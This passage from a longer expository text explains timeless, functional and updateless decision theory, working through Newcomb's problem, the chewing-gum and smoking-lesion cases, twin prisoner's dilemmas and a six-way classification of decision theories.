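Yudkowsky repairs the graph by adding a variable for the unknown product:

first display ← 678 × 987 → second display

A variable of this kind is a computation node. Its value is 669186 with probability 0.5, and a sound calculator always shows that value, so the probability that both displays show 669186 is 0.5 × 1 × 1. Once the observer knows the product, she learns nothing about one display by looking at the other, so the Markov condition holds again.

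The graph still includes the physical causes, with arrows from them to the displays. Suppose each machine has a separate 1 per cent chance of swapping the last two digits. If the first display shows 669186, the observer should be 99 per cent sure that this is the product, and 98.02 per cent sure (0.99² + 0.01²) that the second display will show it too. If a vandal instead forces the first display to show 669186, she learns nothing about the product, and the probability that the second display will show 669186 stays at 50 per cent. Evidence and interventions therefore work as they did with Cheryl's potassium deficiency.

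Yudkowsky distinguishes a computation from an algorithm. A computation, in his sense, is something like the question "what is 678 × 987?", which has one answer. An algorithm is a method for finding answers. One calculator might use long multiplication while the other subtracts 13 × 678 from 678,000, but the graph would still include the same node. A single algorithm can also carry out many computations on different numbers, and the answer to one may reveal little about the answer to another.

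Yudkowsky uses the node for the product to represent uncertainty compactly. He denies that it is a Platonic object, a number outside space and time that acts on the circuits. The arrows from the node to the machines show how the observer should revise her beliefs about the displays once she learns the product. The circuits alone are enough to explain why a display lit up as it did.

The correlated sums X + Y and Y + Z are a more familiar case. Adding a node for the shared term Y to the graph restores the Markov condition, even though Y is not an event that causes the sums.

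The calculators are a good reason to represent the unknown answer somewhere in the model, but they are not yet a reason for an agent to choose as if the answer were up to her. Unconnected events are also correlated in Stern's example of the two meteorologists, and he deals with this by keeping the weight of each hypothesis the same whatever the agent does. An observer could keep the weights of the two possible products fixed in the same way.

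### The agent's decision as an output

TDT's second addition is to treat the agent's own decision as the output of a computation. Her beliefs, desires and way of reasoning when she begins to deliberate determine a question, roughly "which act has the highest expected utility?", and her decision is the answer. Until she finishes, she is in the observer's position, since she has the inputs but does not yet know the output.

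The argument is clearest for an agent that is a computer program. In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, the agent has read all its source code and knows that the predictor has a copy and intends to simulate it, but doesn't yet know what it will do. From the agent's point of view, its act and the contents of the opaque box are correlated, and neither causes the other. The obvious common cause is the code, but the agent has already read it, so the code can't explain the correlation that remains. A causal graph that respects the Markov condition must therefore contain another, unobserved common ancestor. Yudkowsky takes this ancestor to be the output of the calculation the agent is about to perform, and he invites readers to produce a different causal graph that fits the same facts.

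Eells would have rejected one of those facts, because he thought that an agent who knew her own beliefs and desires would find no correlation left between her act and the prediction. His reasoning works if the predictor only found out what the agent wants and believes. But a predictor who runs the agent's code has also worked out what those beliefs and desires lead her to decide. An agent can know her motives completely without knowing what decision they lead to, just as someone can know that 678 and 987 were entered into a calculator without knowing what it will display. Self-knowledge at the start of deliberation therefore screens off whatever gave her those motives, but not a forecast of her decision.

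The argument is weaker when the agent is human and the predictor's methods are unknown. Suppose the predictor judges people by their handwriting, having noticed that those who write with a certain slant tend to take one box. Once the agent has looked at her own handwriting, she may learn nothing more about the forecast from her conclusion, in which case no correlation is left for a computation node to explain. Like Spohn's theory, TDT thus requires the agent to have some view about how the predictor works.

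Douglas Hofstadter had already argued in the 1980s that "superrational" players, facing the same problem from the same position, should expect to reach the same answer and so should choose the act that is best if all of them choose it. Gary Drescher later defended acting for the sake of a goal even when the act does not cause it. Yudkowsky's computation node lets a causal graph represent such ideas and distinguish events that depend on the agent's answer from those that are only correlated with it.

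### The procedure

*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, another of Yudkowsky's 2009 posts, summarizes the theory as a one-sentence instruction to choose as though controlling the logical output of an abstract computation. The agent's full procedure has five steps.

1. Build a causal graph that includes a node for the output of her own decision computation, along with nodes for any other computations whose answers matter and are unknown to her.
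2. Condition on the starting state of that computation, meaning the beliefs, desires and way of reasoning that she knows she has.
3. For each act available to her, set the output node to that act by intervention. This cuts the arrows into the output and lets everything that depends on the output take a new value.
4. Calculate the expected utility in each case.
5. Perform the act with the highest expected utility.

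If s is the starting state, the quantity in the fourth step is

TDT: expected utility of a = Σ P(o | s, do(output = a)) × U(o)

CDT also uses do(), but applies it to the act. In Yudkowsky's own version of the formula, the output is that of "this computation", which is the evaluation of the formula itself.

This self-reference explains why the third step uses an intervention. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* gives an example with acts numbered from 1 upwards, each worth its own number. Suppose there are seven. The agent works out that act 7 is worth 7 and turns to act 6. Because she knows that she always chooses the best act available, she reasons that if she chose act 6, it would have to be worth at least 7, which contradicts the fact that it is worth 6. This faulty inference runs from the output back to the calculation that leads to it, so cutting the arrows into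 the output blocks it. She can still reason forwards from the output to the act and to other people's forecasts of it. Yudkowsky adds that without the cut, an agent might never finish, because she would have to model her own output to decide what it should be.

The second step prevents a different mistake, that of treating the act as further evidence about influences such as genes, upbringing and mood once the agent has accounted for her starting state. These influences all affect that state, so she may use everything she knows about it to judge which genes she has, but not the act she is considering.

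The first step is the hardest. Yudkowsky admits that it would be difficult to write an algorithm for drawing these graphs, since even ordinary causal graphs are hard to learn from data. In the two problems below, a person reads the story and draws the graph.

### Newcomb's problem in the new graph

The centre of the graph is

prediction ← output → act

and the prediction and the act both have arrows to the money. The starting state has arrows to the prediction and the act as well, because the predictor examined the agent and because the agent's own brain moves her hand. She has conditioned on that state, so these arrows give her no further information.

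If she sets the output to "one box", she takes one box, and the probability that the predictor expected this is 0.99. If she sets it to "both", she takes both, and the predictor expected that with probability 0.99. The expected utilities are the familiar ones:

| Variable the agent sets | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Act (CDT) | 1,000,000q | 1,000,000q + 1,000 |
| Output (TDT) | 990,000 | 11,000 |

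Both rows come from the same graph. An agent who intervenes on her act cuts the arrow from the output to the act, so none of the acts she is considering affects the prediction. A causal theorist can therefore add the computation node to her model and still take both boxes. She would take one box only if she also intervened on the output instead of her act.

In this problem, the TDT figures match those of evidential decision theory because an evidential agent who knew her starting state, and who treated her act as evidence about the output of her reasoning, would give the box the same probabilities of being full. The figures also match Spohn's for the two decisions, but for Spohn the arrow from the decision to the prediction represents physical causation between two dated events. In TDT, the arrow from the output to the prediction implies no order in time, so the agent doesn't need to have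 decided before the prediction was made. The same graph fits the twin prisoner's dilemma, with the twin's choice in place of the prediction.

A TDT agent's choice depends on how confident she is that this arrow exists. A predictor who relies on handwriting may be right 99 per cent of the time without following anyone's reasoning. In that case, if what the agent knows about her starting state includes her handwriting, no arrow runs from the output to the prediction, and she takes both boxes. But even a small chance that the predictor did follow her reasoning favours taking one box. The threshold is about 0.001, by the same calculation as for Spohn's early graph.

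Two-boxers could object to Spohn that a decision made after the prediction cannot have caused it. That objection does not apply to timeless decision theory, because the arrow from the computation's output is not meant to represent an earlier event causing a later one. Two-boxers have to argue instead that this kind of dependence, even if it exists, gives an agent no reason to act.

### Chewing gum in the new graph

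In Yudkowsky's graph of the chewing-gum problem, the gene influences which decision computation a person carries out. In simplified form, the graph is

death ← gene → starting state → act ← output

with a further arrow from the act to death, since chewing gives some protection. Suppose that the gene works by making people crave gum, and that the agent knows whether she has the craving. Her risks are then those of Eells's agent. Chewing lowers her risk of death from 90.2 to 80.9 per cent if she has the craving, and from 19.8 to 16.1 per cent if she does not, so she chews in either case. The only arrow out of the output leads to the act, and the act affects her risk only through the protection that gum gives. No arrow leads from the output to the gene. The arrow from the gene does reach her starting state, but she has already taken that into account, so changing the output doesn't change the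 probability that she has the gene.

Yudkowsky says that observing one's own desires plays the part of Eells's tickle. For Eells, the tickle made both the gene and the prediction independent of the act, but in TDT it does so only for the gene, and the prediction still depends on the output of the agent's computation.

CDT also recommends chewing, but Yudkowsky thinks it relies on a mistaken calculation. The CDT agent who deleted a factor put her chance of dying if she chewed at 48.5 per cent, because she used the gene's frequency in the whole population. Among people who actually chew, 80.9 per cent die. He thinks the same mistake is harmless in the gene cases but costs a CDT agent money in Newcomb's problem, where she takes the probability that the box is full to be the base rate, whatever she chooses.

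This criticism applies to a causal agent who ignores what she knows about herself. Lewis's version of CDT weights each hypothesis by the agent's current confidence in it. If she notices a craving, she should become 90 per cent confident that she has the gene, and she then gets the same 80.9 and 90.2 per cent as everyone else. Likewise, a causal agent who knows that she will take both boxes expects the opaque one to be empty. She and a TDT agent can agree about what will probably happen in each problem, but in Newcomb's problem they disagree about what would have happened if she had chosen differently.

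Nozick asked one-boxers what difference could justify rejecting the dominant act in Newcomb's problem and performing it in the gene cases, since the agent's act is evidence about the state in both. According to TDT, the difference is in how the state is related to the agent's computation. In Newcomb's problem, the state of the box depends on the computation's output, because the predictor worked that output out. In the gene cases, whether she has the gene helps to determine which computation she runs, but she would have the gene or lack it whatever the output was.

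Nozick considered only two candidates, evidence and causal influence. Timeless decision theory adds a third, dependence on a shared computation, and two-boxers will resist this part of the answer. They can accept that the two graphs differ and still say, with Nozick, that dominance reasoning fails only where the act influences the state.

### When the gene shapes the deliberation

Besides making gum attractive, a gene might change how people reason, so that carriers conclude "chew" more often. If so, the gene seems to be a cause of the decision itself, and the agent's conclusion would be evidence that she has it.

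Yudkowsky's graph already allows for this, because the gene selects which computation the agent runs, not what that computation outputs. A sticking key may cause a calculator to multiply 678 by 988 instead of 987, but it can't change what 678 × 987 is. Similarly, a gene may cause one person to ask which act is most pleasant and another to ask which is safest, and these questions have separate nodes in the graph. An agent who knows which question she is asking already has whatever evidence that gives about her genes, and she gets no more by answering it.

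This also affects how she should read the study. Anyone who follows TDT and cares only about survival will chew gum whether or not they have the gene. If all the participants had been like this, they would all have chewed, and the study would have found no connection between chewing and the gene. Since it did find one, the participants must have differed in what they wanted or how they reasoned. Their choices are evidence about the agent's genes only to the extent that she is unsure which of them she resembles.

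An agent who can't tell what she wants is a harder case. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* concedes that such an agent takes "a step outside" the theory as formulated. Lewis raised the same difficulty for Eells. When self-knowledge fails, an evidential agent goes back to abstaining from gum, because her act is bad news again. A TDT agent still cuts the arrows into the output, so she still doesn't treat her choice as a symptom, but she may be unable to identify the node she is supposed to set. If the gene determines which of two computations she is running, and she can't tell which, "this computation" doesn't pick out either node in her graph.

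In *Two-boxing, smoking and chewing gum in Medical Newcomb problems*, Caspar Oesterheld turned the gum problem into a version of Newcomb's problem. In this version, a study has shown that most people who take both boxes have a certain gene and that people who take one box do not. The predictor, Omega, examines the agent's DNA instead of simulating the agent, and puts the million in the opaque box if the gene is absent. Taking the extra thousand corresponds to chewing gum, and an empty box corresponds to the abscess. Oesterheld nonetheless expected most of his readers to take one box.

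If the gene works through the agent's starting state, TDT gives the same advice in both problems. She knows her starting state, the probability that the box is full does not depend on her output, and taking both boxes gains her $1,000. A reader who would chew the gum but take one box from Omega needs a reason to treat the two cases differently.

*Did EDT get it right all along?* objects that the story never explains how the gene and the choice come to be correlated, and so questions whether it belongs with the medical problems. TDT's recommendation depends on that explanation. If the gene simply makes people fond of small, certain gains, TDT recommends taking both boxes. But Omega might instead have found the gene by studying which genes go with which decision algorithm, a possibility that Wei Dai raised. If many participants in that study reasoned as the agent does, its results depended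 on the output of that reasoning. Had the output been to take one box, these participants would have done so, and Omega might have put money in the boxes of people with their genes. An arrow would then run from the output, through the study, to the contents of the agent's box, and TDT could recommend taking one box. The DNA test is the same in both versions, but the reasoning that the agent is now carrying out affected how Omega uses it only in the second.

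### Determining without changing

Many people take both boxes because they cannot change what is already in the opaque one. Yudkowsky agrees that they cannot, but he points out that nobody can change the future in this sense either. A thing changes when it is one way at one time and another way later. A cup of tea can be full at noon and empty at one o'clock, but it has only one condition at one o'clock. If someone decides at noon to drink the tea, her decision *determines* that condition without changing it, because the cup was never full at one o'clock.

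Yudkowsky thinks that the agent's choice determines the contents of the opaque box in the same way. The box either held the million all along or was empty all along, and which one depends on the output of the computation that she and the predictor both carried out. This is why he calls the theory timeless.

He applies the distinction to a variation of the problem that Gardner described. The opaque box contains a slip of paper with a large number on it, and the agent wins the million if the number is prime. She is not allowed to test whether the number is prime before choosing. The predictor wrote down a prime if she expected the agent to take only the opaque box, and a composite number if she expected the agent to take both. The agent's choice cannot make a composite number prime, so it seems that the agent may as well take both boxes.

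No one can affect whether a particular number is prime. But which number the predictor wrote down depends on the prediction, and in TDT's graph the prediction depends on the agent's output. Her decision can therefore determine that the paper has a prime on it without changing anything about the number itself.

If an agent is a program, its choice follows from its code as strictly as a number's primality follows from its digits. Both are fixed in advance but unknown until someone computes them. The program's deliberation still matters, because the code produces the choice only through that deliberation. The agent can therefore regard its output as fixed and still have to decide, just as a calculator has to multiply even though the product is already fixed.

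Two-boxers can give up the word "change" and keep their main argument, which is that the contents of the box do not causally depend on what the agent does now, while the condition of the cup at one o'clock does. In Gibbard and Harper's terms, the box would contain the same thing whichever act she performed. The distinction between determining and changing removes a bad reason for taking both boxes, but it doesn't refute this argument, because it doesn't settle which events an agent's choice determines.

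Drescher suggested another way to describe the theory in his reply to *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*. Yudkowsky's agent thinks of herself as an abstract computation that several physical things may carry out, and she asks what this computation brings about. Drescher's agent thinks of herself as one particular physical thing and asks what would be true if she performed a certain act. To answer, she supposes that the computation behind the act had the corresponding output wherever it runs. Drescher believed the two formulations always lead to the same choice.

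He preferred the second for some purposes because it makes TDT easier to compare with its rivals. CDT and TDT both start from "if I were to do this" but differ over what else to suppose. The second may also suit human beings, who are not built to follow TDT and must be persuaded of it while thinking about their own acts in the ordinary way. It makes clear that a two-boxer would have to accept that if she were to take only one box this morning, the predictor would have expected it last night.

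## Act, policy or algorithm: which variable the agent sets

In causal decision theory, Spohn's theory and timeless decision theory, an agent sets a variable in a causal graph to the value with the best expected results. Their recommendations differ because the agent sets a different variable in each. If she observes something before she chooses, the theories may also differ in whether she sets a single act for the situation she is in or a policy, which is a rule giving an act for each possible observation.

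### Three candidates

An intervention can set any variable in a graph, so the method doesn't determine which one should represent the agent's choice. In *Decision theory* (2009), Anna Salamon describes three candidates: the agent's act, the agent's "innards", and the output of the algorithm the agent is running.

The innards are the physical circuitry between what the agent senses and what she does. An agent who sets this variable in Newcomb's problem reasons that if she had the circuitry of a one-boxer, the predictor would have found it when scanning her brain and filled the box. She therefore takes one box, as does an agent who sets the output of her algorithm, while an agent who sets her act takes both.

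In a prisoner's dilemma against a player who cannot scan anyone's brain, an agent who sets her innards (her circuitry) defects, because they have no physical effect on the other player. An agent who instead sets the output of her algorithm cooperates if she thinks it likely enough that the other player is running the same algorithm.

Salamon explains that an agent must treat whichever variable she sets as independent of everything except its effects, once she has taken account of what she knows. An agent who sets her act must therefore treat it as unrelated to a forecast that is right 99 per cent of the time. An agent who sets her innards can accept that the forecast depends on them, but she must treat them as unrelated to the innards of an identical twin. An agent who sets her algorithm's output avoids both assumptions, but the graph then has to show everything else that depends on the algorithm.

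Spohn's decision node is closest to the innards. It belongs to one agent at one time, a cerebroscope can detect it, and it has no effect on a stranger in another room. But it contains an intention to perform a particular act, whereas the innards, like a policy, determine how the agent would respond to any input. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, credit Yudkowsky and Spohn with independently discovering that an agent should set the logical output of her algorithm. That description fits Yudkowsky's theory better than Spohn's, since Spohn's players cooperate only if their decisions influence each other.

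### A variable for the policy

Cheryl eats a banana with probability 0.9 on days when she has a potassium deficiency and 0.1 on other days. In an ordinary causal graph, these two probabilities are fixed. In a mechanised causal graph, they are the value of another variable, called the mechanism of the banana, which has its own arrow into the banana variable. A dietician who hands Cheryl a banana one morning sets the banana variable. If he instead trained her to reach for an apple whenever she was deficient, he would set the mechanism, and what she ate would still depend on the deficiency, but in a new way.

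MacDermott and colleagues give every ordinary variable exactly one mechanism as a parent. The mechanism's value fixes how probable each value of the variable is, given the variable's ordinary causes. The mechanism of the agent's act is her policy.

One mechanism can also affect another. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has studied how the agent makes choices, so the agent's policy affects the mechanism of the prediction, here called the predictor's rule:

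act ← policy → predictor's rule → prediction

The act and the prediction both have arrows to the money. The policy now explains why they match, so the graph doesn't need a separate variable for the agent's predisposition.

Write A for the act, Π for the policy, U for utility and x for whatever the agent has observed. With E for the expected value, the three main theories compare the following quantities:

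EDT: E[U | A = a, observation = x]

CDT: E[U | do(A = a), observation = x]

FDT: E[U | do(Π = π)]

In Newcomb's problem the agent observes nothing before choosing, so a policy is a choice of one box or two. Under EDT, taking one box is evidence about the agent's policy, and therefore about the predictor's rule and the prediction. CDT cuts the arrow from the policy to the act, so the act is no longer evidence about any of these. FDT sets the policy, which affects both the act and the prediction, so the expected values are $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both.

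Yudkowsky and Soares describe functional decision theory (FDT), the successor to TDT, as choosing the output of one's decision function, wherever that function is computed. MacDermott and colleagues present it as CDT with two changes. The agent sets her policy without conditioning on what she has observed, and the arrows in her graph can represent logical dependence as well as physical causation. The twin prisoner's dilemma shows the effect of the logical arrows, and Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes shows the effect of choosing a policy.

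The theories also require different information. EDT requires only records of what similar agents observe, do and receive. CDT requires something like an experiment in which someone outside the system assigns acts at random and the predictor cannot foresee the assignments. An experimenter could likewise assign policies at random, but nobody has described an experiment that would reveal the logical arrows.

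### The twin prisoner's dilemma

When the twins are programs with identical source code, compiling the code gives each program its policy. If the arrows represent only physical causes, the graph is

act ← policy ← source code → twin's policy → twin's act

Setting the agent's policy cuts the arrow from the source code to the policy, so it doesn't change what the twin does. Suppose the payoffs are the same as in Ann and Bob's game and the twin cooperates with probability p. Cooperating is then worth 2p and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1, so the agent defects. The result is the same if the agent chooses an act instead of a policy, because neither physically affects the twin.

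The agent could instead suppose that the source code compiles differently wherever anyone compiles it. The graph is then

act ← policy → twin's policy → twin's act

If she sets the policy to "cooperate", both players cooperate and she gets 2. If she sets it to "defect", she gets 1. The game now has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, and an FDT agent cooperates.

These two graphs describe the same pair of computers. MacDermott and colleagues point out that fully specifying a variable in a causal model requires saying how to measure it and how to intervene on it. In both graphs, inspecting the agent's compiled program gives the same measurement of its policy, but one intervention changes a single program while the other changes what the shared code does everywhere.

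Soares and Fallenstein note that an engineer who can alter only one of the two programs after the copying should make it defect, while an engineer writing an agent that will later play against its own copy should make it cooperate. A program that follows CDT and can rewrite itself would make the same distinction. Before the copying, it would rewrite itself to cooperate, because that would cause its copy to cooperate too. After the copying, it would no longer have this reason, because rewriting itself would not change the copy.

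A physical policy therefore exists at a particular time, and that time matters in Newcomb's problem too. MacDermott and colleagues' graph has a single node for the policy, so even a causal theorist who sets her policy takes one box. She could object that the graph needs two nodes, one for the policy that the predictor studied and one for the policy that she can still choose. Setting the later policy would not affect the prediction, so she would take both boxes. Spohn faces the same difficulty when the agent first hears about the boxes after the forecast. The output of a computation is not tied to a time, so an FDT agent can use a single node.

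Cooperating can still be the better choice when the twin is imperfect. Soares and Fallenstein consider an opponent who does the same as the agent 80 per cent of the time and the opposite otherwise. If the opponent's choice depends on the agent's algorithm in this way, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. Cooperation is better whenever the opponent matches the agent more than 75 per cent of the time.

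### Transparent Newcomb

Suppose both boxes are transparent, so the agent can see whether the second box holds the million before choosing. The predictor put the million there if and only if she expected the agent to take only that box *upon seeing it full*. As before, the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time.

An agent who sees two full boxes can take one and leave with $1,000,000 or take both and leave with $1,001,000. EDT and CDT both recommend taking both. An EDT agent already sees the million, so her act gives her no evidence about it. Once she conditions on what she sees, the million is independent of the prediction, and only the extra thousand depends on her act.

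The calculation is different for an agent who chooses a policy before taking account of what she sees. She has four policies to compare.

| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take both | 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $990,010 |
| Take one | Take one | 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = $11,000 |
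| Take both | Take one | 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = $10,010 |

The best policy is to take one box if the million is there and both if it is not. An agent who follows it and sees a full box leaves the extra thousand behind, even though she knows that taking it would not make the million disappear.

The agent gets this result only if she chooses a policy without conditioning on what she has seen. If she first conditions on seeing the box full and then compares policies, every policy starts with the million in place, and those that take both boxes come out $1,000 ahead. MacDermott and colleagues therefore prefer the word "updateless" to "policy selection". The result does not depend on the logical arrows, because a causal theorist who chose a policy without updating would also take one box, provided that the predictor had studied the policy she was setting.

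Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Derek Parfit's story of a hitchhiker has the same structure. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver will take her to the city only if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can detect lies with 99 per cent accuracy but cannot enforce payment. Once the agent is in the city, she is safe whether or not she pays, just as the agent with two full boxes has the million whether or not she takes the thousand. An agent who follows EDT or CDT would not pay, so the driver will probably leave her in the desert. People who would take both boxes often think the hitchhiker should pay.

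### From TDT to FDT

A TDT agent conditions on a starting state that includes anything she has already observed. If she has seen that the box contains the million, the procedure, taken literally, treats the million as settled, so she takes both boxes. The graph still contains TDT's logical arrow from the output to the prediction, but the arrow cannot affect the contents of a box that she has taken as given.

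This feature leads to what philosophers call dynamic inconsistency, in which an agent makes a choice she would earlier have wanted to rule out. *Timeline of decision theory* dates one well-known example, counterfactual mugging, to a post by Vladimir Nesov in March 2009. In one version, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $1,000, but only if she predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 1,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $450. After the coin has landed tails, paying only loses the agent $100. According to the wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory*, both CDT and EDT agents would refuse at that point, although they would have seen the value of agreeing if asked beforehand.

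Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) first stated what became updateless decision theory. Dai asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm that has its own source code, S, and a string, X, of all its memories and sensory data, and must choose an output, Y. In an updateless theory, the algorithm uses X to identify which of its outputs it is choosing, but not to rule out situations in which it would have received a different input. So the agent who lost the toss still counts the $1,000 she would have won on heads.

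Dai later had the algorithm choose a complete policy instead of one output at a time. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the revised rule as a sum over the possible histories E of everything the algorithm might affect:

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

Here f is a policy and M(f, E) is the probability of the history E if the algorithm follows f. The algorithm finds the best policy before looking at its input, then applies that policy to the input. Once it has stored the policy, it has no more expected utilities to calculate.

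The revision matters when several copies of an agent must coordinate. Suppose one copy is in a red room and another is in a blue room, and they win a prize only if one presses the left button and the other presses the right. If the copy in the red room sets only her response to "red", she has to guess her response to "blue", and both buttons may look equally good. If both copies break the tie by pressing left, they lose. If the agent instead sets a policy for both rooms, she can choose left in the red room and right in the blue room, which wins every time.

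FDT also treats the response to each observation as a separate output. With P for the agent's probabilities and G for her graph, the agent sets

do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)

where FDT(P, G, x) is a node for the output of her decision function given the observation x. When a CDT agent sees that the box is full, she conditions on its being full. An FDT agent instead sets the node for her response to a full box. This model has to contain a name for a function that takes the model itself as an input, but such self-reference is possible. Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that programs can contain accurate descriptions of themselves.

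When she imagines taking both boxes, the FDT agent therefore imagines that the predictor probably foresaw this and left the box empty. In that case, her response to an empty box would control what she did. Let q be her probability of taking both boxes if the box is empty. The two responses to a full box are then worth

one box: 990,000 + 10q

both boxes: 10,010 + 990q

Taking one box is better for every value of q. When q is 1, taking one box is worth $990,010 and taking both is worth $11,000, as in the table of policies. Yudkowsky and Soares use this simpler version, which chooses one act at a time, throughout their paper. They say they prefer the version that chooses policies, but that the two differ only in some problems with more than one agent.

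FDT also explains more fully than TDT why outputs should match. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviour *subjunctively depends* on that function. A scribe who copies a calculator's display also subjunctively depends on the calculator, since she would write something different if its display were different. Causal dependence is therefore a special case of subjunctive dependence. If two calculators both happen to be pink, neither one's colour depends on the other's, so an agent may ignore such a coincidence when choosing. Yudkowsky and Soares take no position on whether functions exist apart from the systems that compute them.

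Separate nodes also handle the case that caused trouble for TDT, in which an agent cannot tell what she wants. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the smoking problem, the lesion makes an agent value smoking at $1,000, while someone without it would pay $1 to avoid smoking. The two sets of desires give two decision functions, each with its own node. An agent with the lesion sets the node for the function she is running, even if she cannot identify it by introspection. If p is her probability of having the lesion, the expected value of smoking is $1,000p higher than that of not smoking, because this node controls her act only if she has the lesion.

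This works for a program because it can calculate with its desires without having a description of them. It is harder to see how a person could compare smoking with abstaining without finding out whether she likes smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares call the smoking problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it.

### Six theories

An agent may or may not condition on what she has observed. She can also assess her options by what they are evidence for, what they physically cause, or what logically depends on them. MacDermott and colleagues combine these possibilities in a table of six theories. They call a theory updateful if it conditions on the agent's observations.

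| Theory | What the agent does in the model | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Conditions on observations and act | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| CDT | Conditions on observations, sets act; physical arrows | Both | Both | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | Conditions on observations, sets act; logical arrows | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | Conditions on policy | One box | One box | Cooperate |
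| Updateless CDT | Sets policy; physical arrows | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | Sets policy; logical arrows | One box | One box | Cooperate |

(In the last two columns, the agent in transparent Newcomb sees two full boxes, and the twins run the same code.)

The authors say they know of no earlier version of updateful FDT, though they note some similarity to Spohn's theory. In their version, the arrow runs backwards, from the act to the policy, so choosing an act helps determine the prediction. Spohn's shadow arrow from the act to the prediction has the same effect. But Spohn would not recommend cooperating with a twin whose decision is causally separate from the agent's. TDT, taken literally, is a better match because it gives all three verdicts in that row.

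The three problems in the table do not separate all six theories. EDT and updateful FDT give the same verdicts, as do updateless EDT and FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a case, XOR blackmail, that is meant to separate the first pair. An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor who knows the truth writes to demand $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if either the house is sound and the agent will pay, or the house has termites and the agent will refuse.

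When the letter arrives, paying is conclusive evidence that the house is sound. An EDT agent therefore expects to lose $1,000 if she pays and $1,000,000 if she refuses, so she pays. A CDT agent refuses, because paying has no effect on termites. Let t be the probability of termites before any letter arrives. A policy of paying has an expected cost of 1,000,000t + 1,000(1 − t), and a policy of refusing costs 1,000,000t. The policy affects whether the letter arrives but gives no information about the house, so all three updateless theories recommend refusing.

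MacDermott and colleagues expect updateful FDT to refuse to pay as well, but their formula does not guarantee it. If the agent's choice helps determine whether the predictor sends the letter, conditioning on the letter's arrival makes the choice evidence about termites again, and paying looks better. To refuse, the agent must settle the probability of termites before comparing the two choices, as TDT requires. How the theory combines observations with interventions therefore matters as much as which variable it sets.

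Updateless EDT and FDT may differ over chewing gum, depending on how the gene works. With the frequencies and death rates used earlier, the risk of death is 48.5 per cent for always chewing, 55 per cent for never chewing, and about 50 per cent for chewing only with a craving. If the gene affects who has the craving but not how people respond to it, the agent's policy is no evidence about her genes, and both theories recommend always chewing. If carriers are also more likely to adopt a policy of chewing, adopting it is evidence that she has the gene. Updateless EDT may then recommend abstaining, while FDT still recommends chewing.

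MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT and FDT disagree only in problems of this kind, which many philosophers consider poorly defined. They regard updateless EDT as a substitute for FDT that is adequate for most purposes and does not need the logical arrows.

### Predictions about policies

In some versions of transparent Newcomb, the predictor fills the box if she expects the agent to take one box. This description can be contradictory. Suppose the agent's policy is to take one box if and only if the million is missing. If the predictor expects the agent to take one box, she puts the million in, and the agent takes both. If she expects the agent to take both, she leaves the million out, and the agent takes one. Her prediction is wrong either way, so no predictor could be right about this agent 99 per cent of the time.

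The graph of such a problem contains a loop, because the prediction affects what the agent sees and does, while the act determines the prediction:

prediction → act → prediction

The problem arises even if the arrows do not represent causes. This agent takes one box only when the box is empty, so the box cannot be full in 99 per cent of the cases in which she takes one box. An evidential theorist, who uses only probabilities, therefore has the same problem as a causal theorist.

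Christopher Meacham avoided the contradiction by stipulating that agents may not follow such policies. MacDermott and colleagues instead let the prediction depend on the policy. The predictor forecasts what the agent *would* do upon seeing a full box, and this forecast can be correct even if the agent never sees one. The contrary agent would take both boxes if she saw the million, so the predictor usually leaves the box empty, and the agent takes only the empty box. Her expected winnings are the $10,010 in the bottom row of the table of policies. Any policy is now compatible with any degree of accuracy, because the loop has gone:

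act ← policy → predictor's rule → prediction → act

An arrow from the prediction to the act creates no cycle here because no arrow leads from the act back to the policy. In the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem, the agent sees nothing relevant before she chooses, so predicting her act is equivalent to predicting her policy.

### Disputes about the classification

The six theories simplify a scheme that Scott Garrabrant proposed informally in 2021. Garrabrant classified theories by whether they are evidential or causal, whether they are updateful or updateless, and whether the agent thinks of herself as a physical object or as an algorithm. MacDermott and colleagues reduce the eight possible combinations to six by merging two pairs, because they think the last distinction makes no difference to an evidential theorist. Evidence about what this agent decides now is also evidence about what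 similar agents decide in similar situations, and vice versa.

Dai's theory complicates this simplification. Dai intended it to be evidential and updateless, with the agent as an algorithm, so it should be the same as updateless EDT. Yet the two seem to disagree about the smoking lesion. One explanation is that learning what source code outputs may tell an agent something different from learning which policy a physical person follows. MacDermott and colleagues prefer to group Dai's theory with FDT, because both seem intended to track the same kind of dependence. They add that the comparison is hard to settle because neither theory has a full formal definition.

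*The entangled dimensions of decision theory*, a later online essay, questions whether all these differences belong in one table. It separates how an agent should evaluate a probability distribution over outcomes from which distribution she should use, two issues that discussions of FDT often treat as one. The six theories differ only on the second, since all of them maximise expected utility. Someone who rejects expected utility could still be updateful or updateless.

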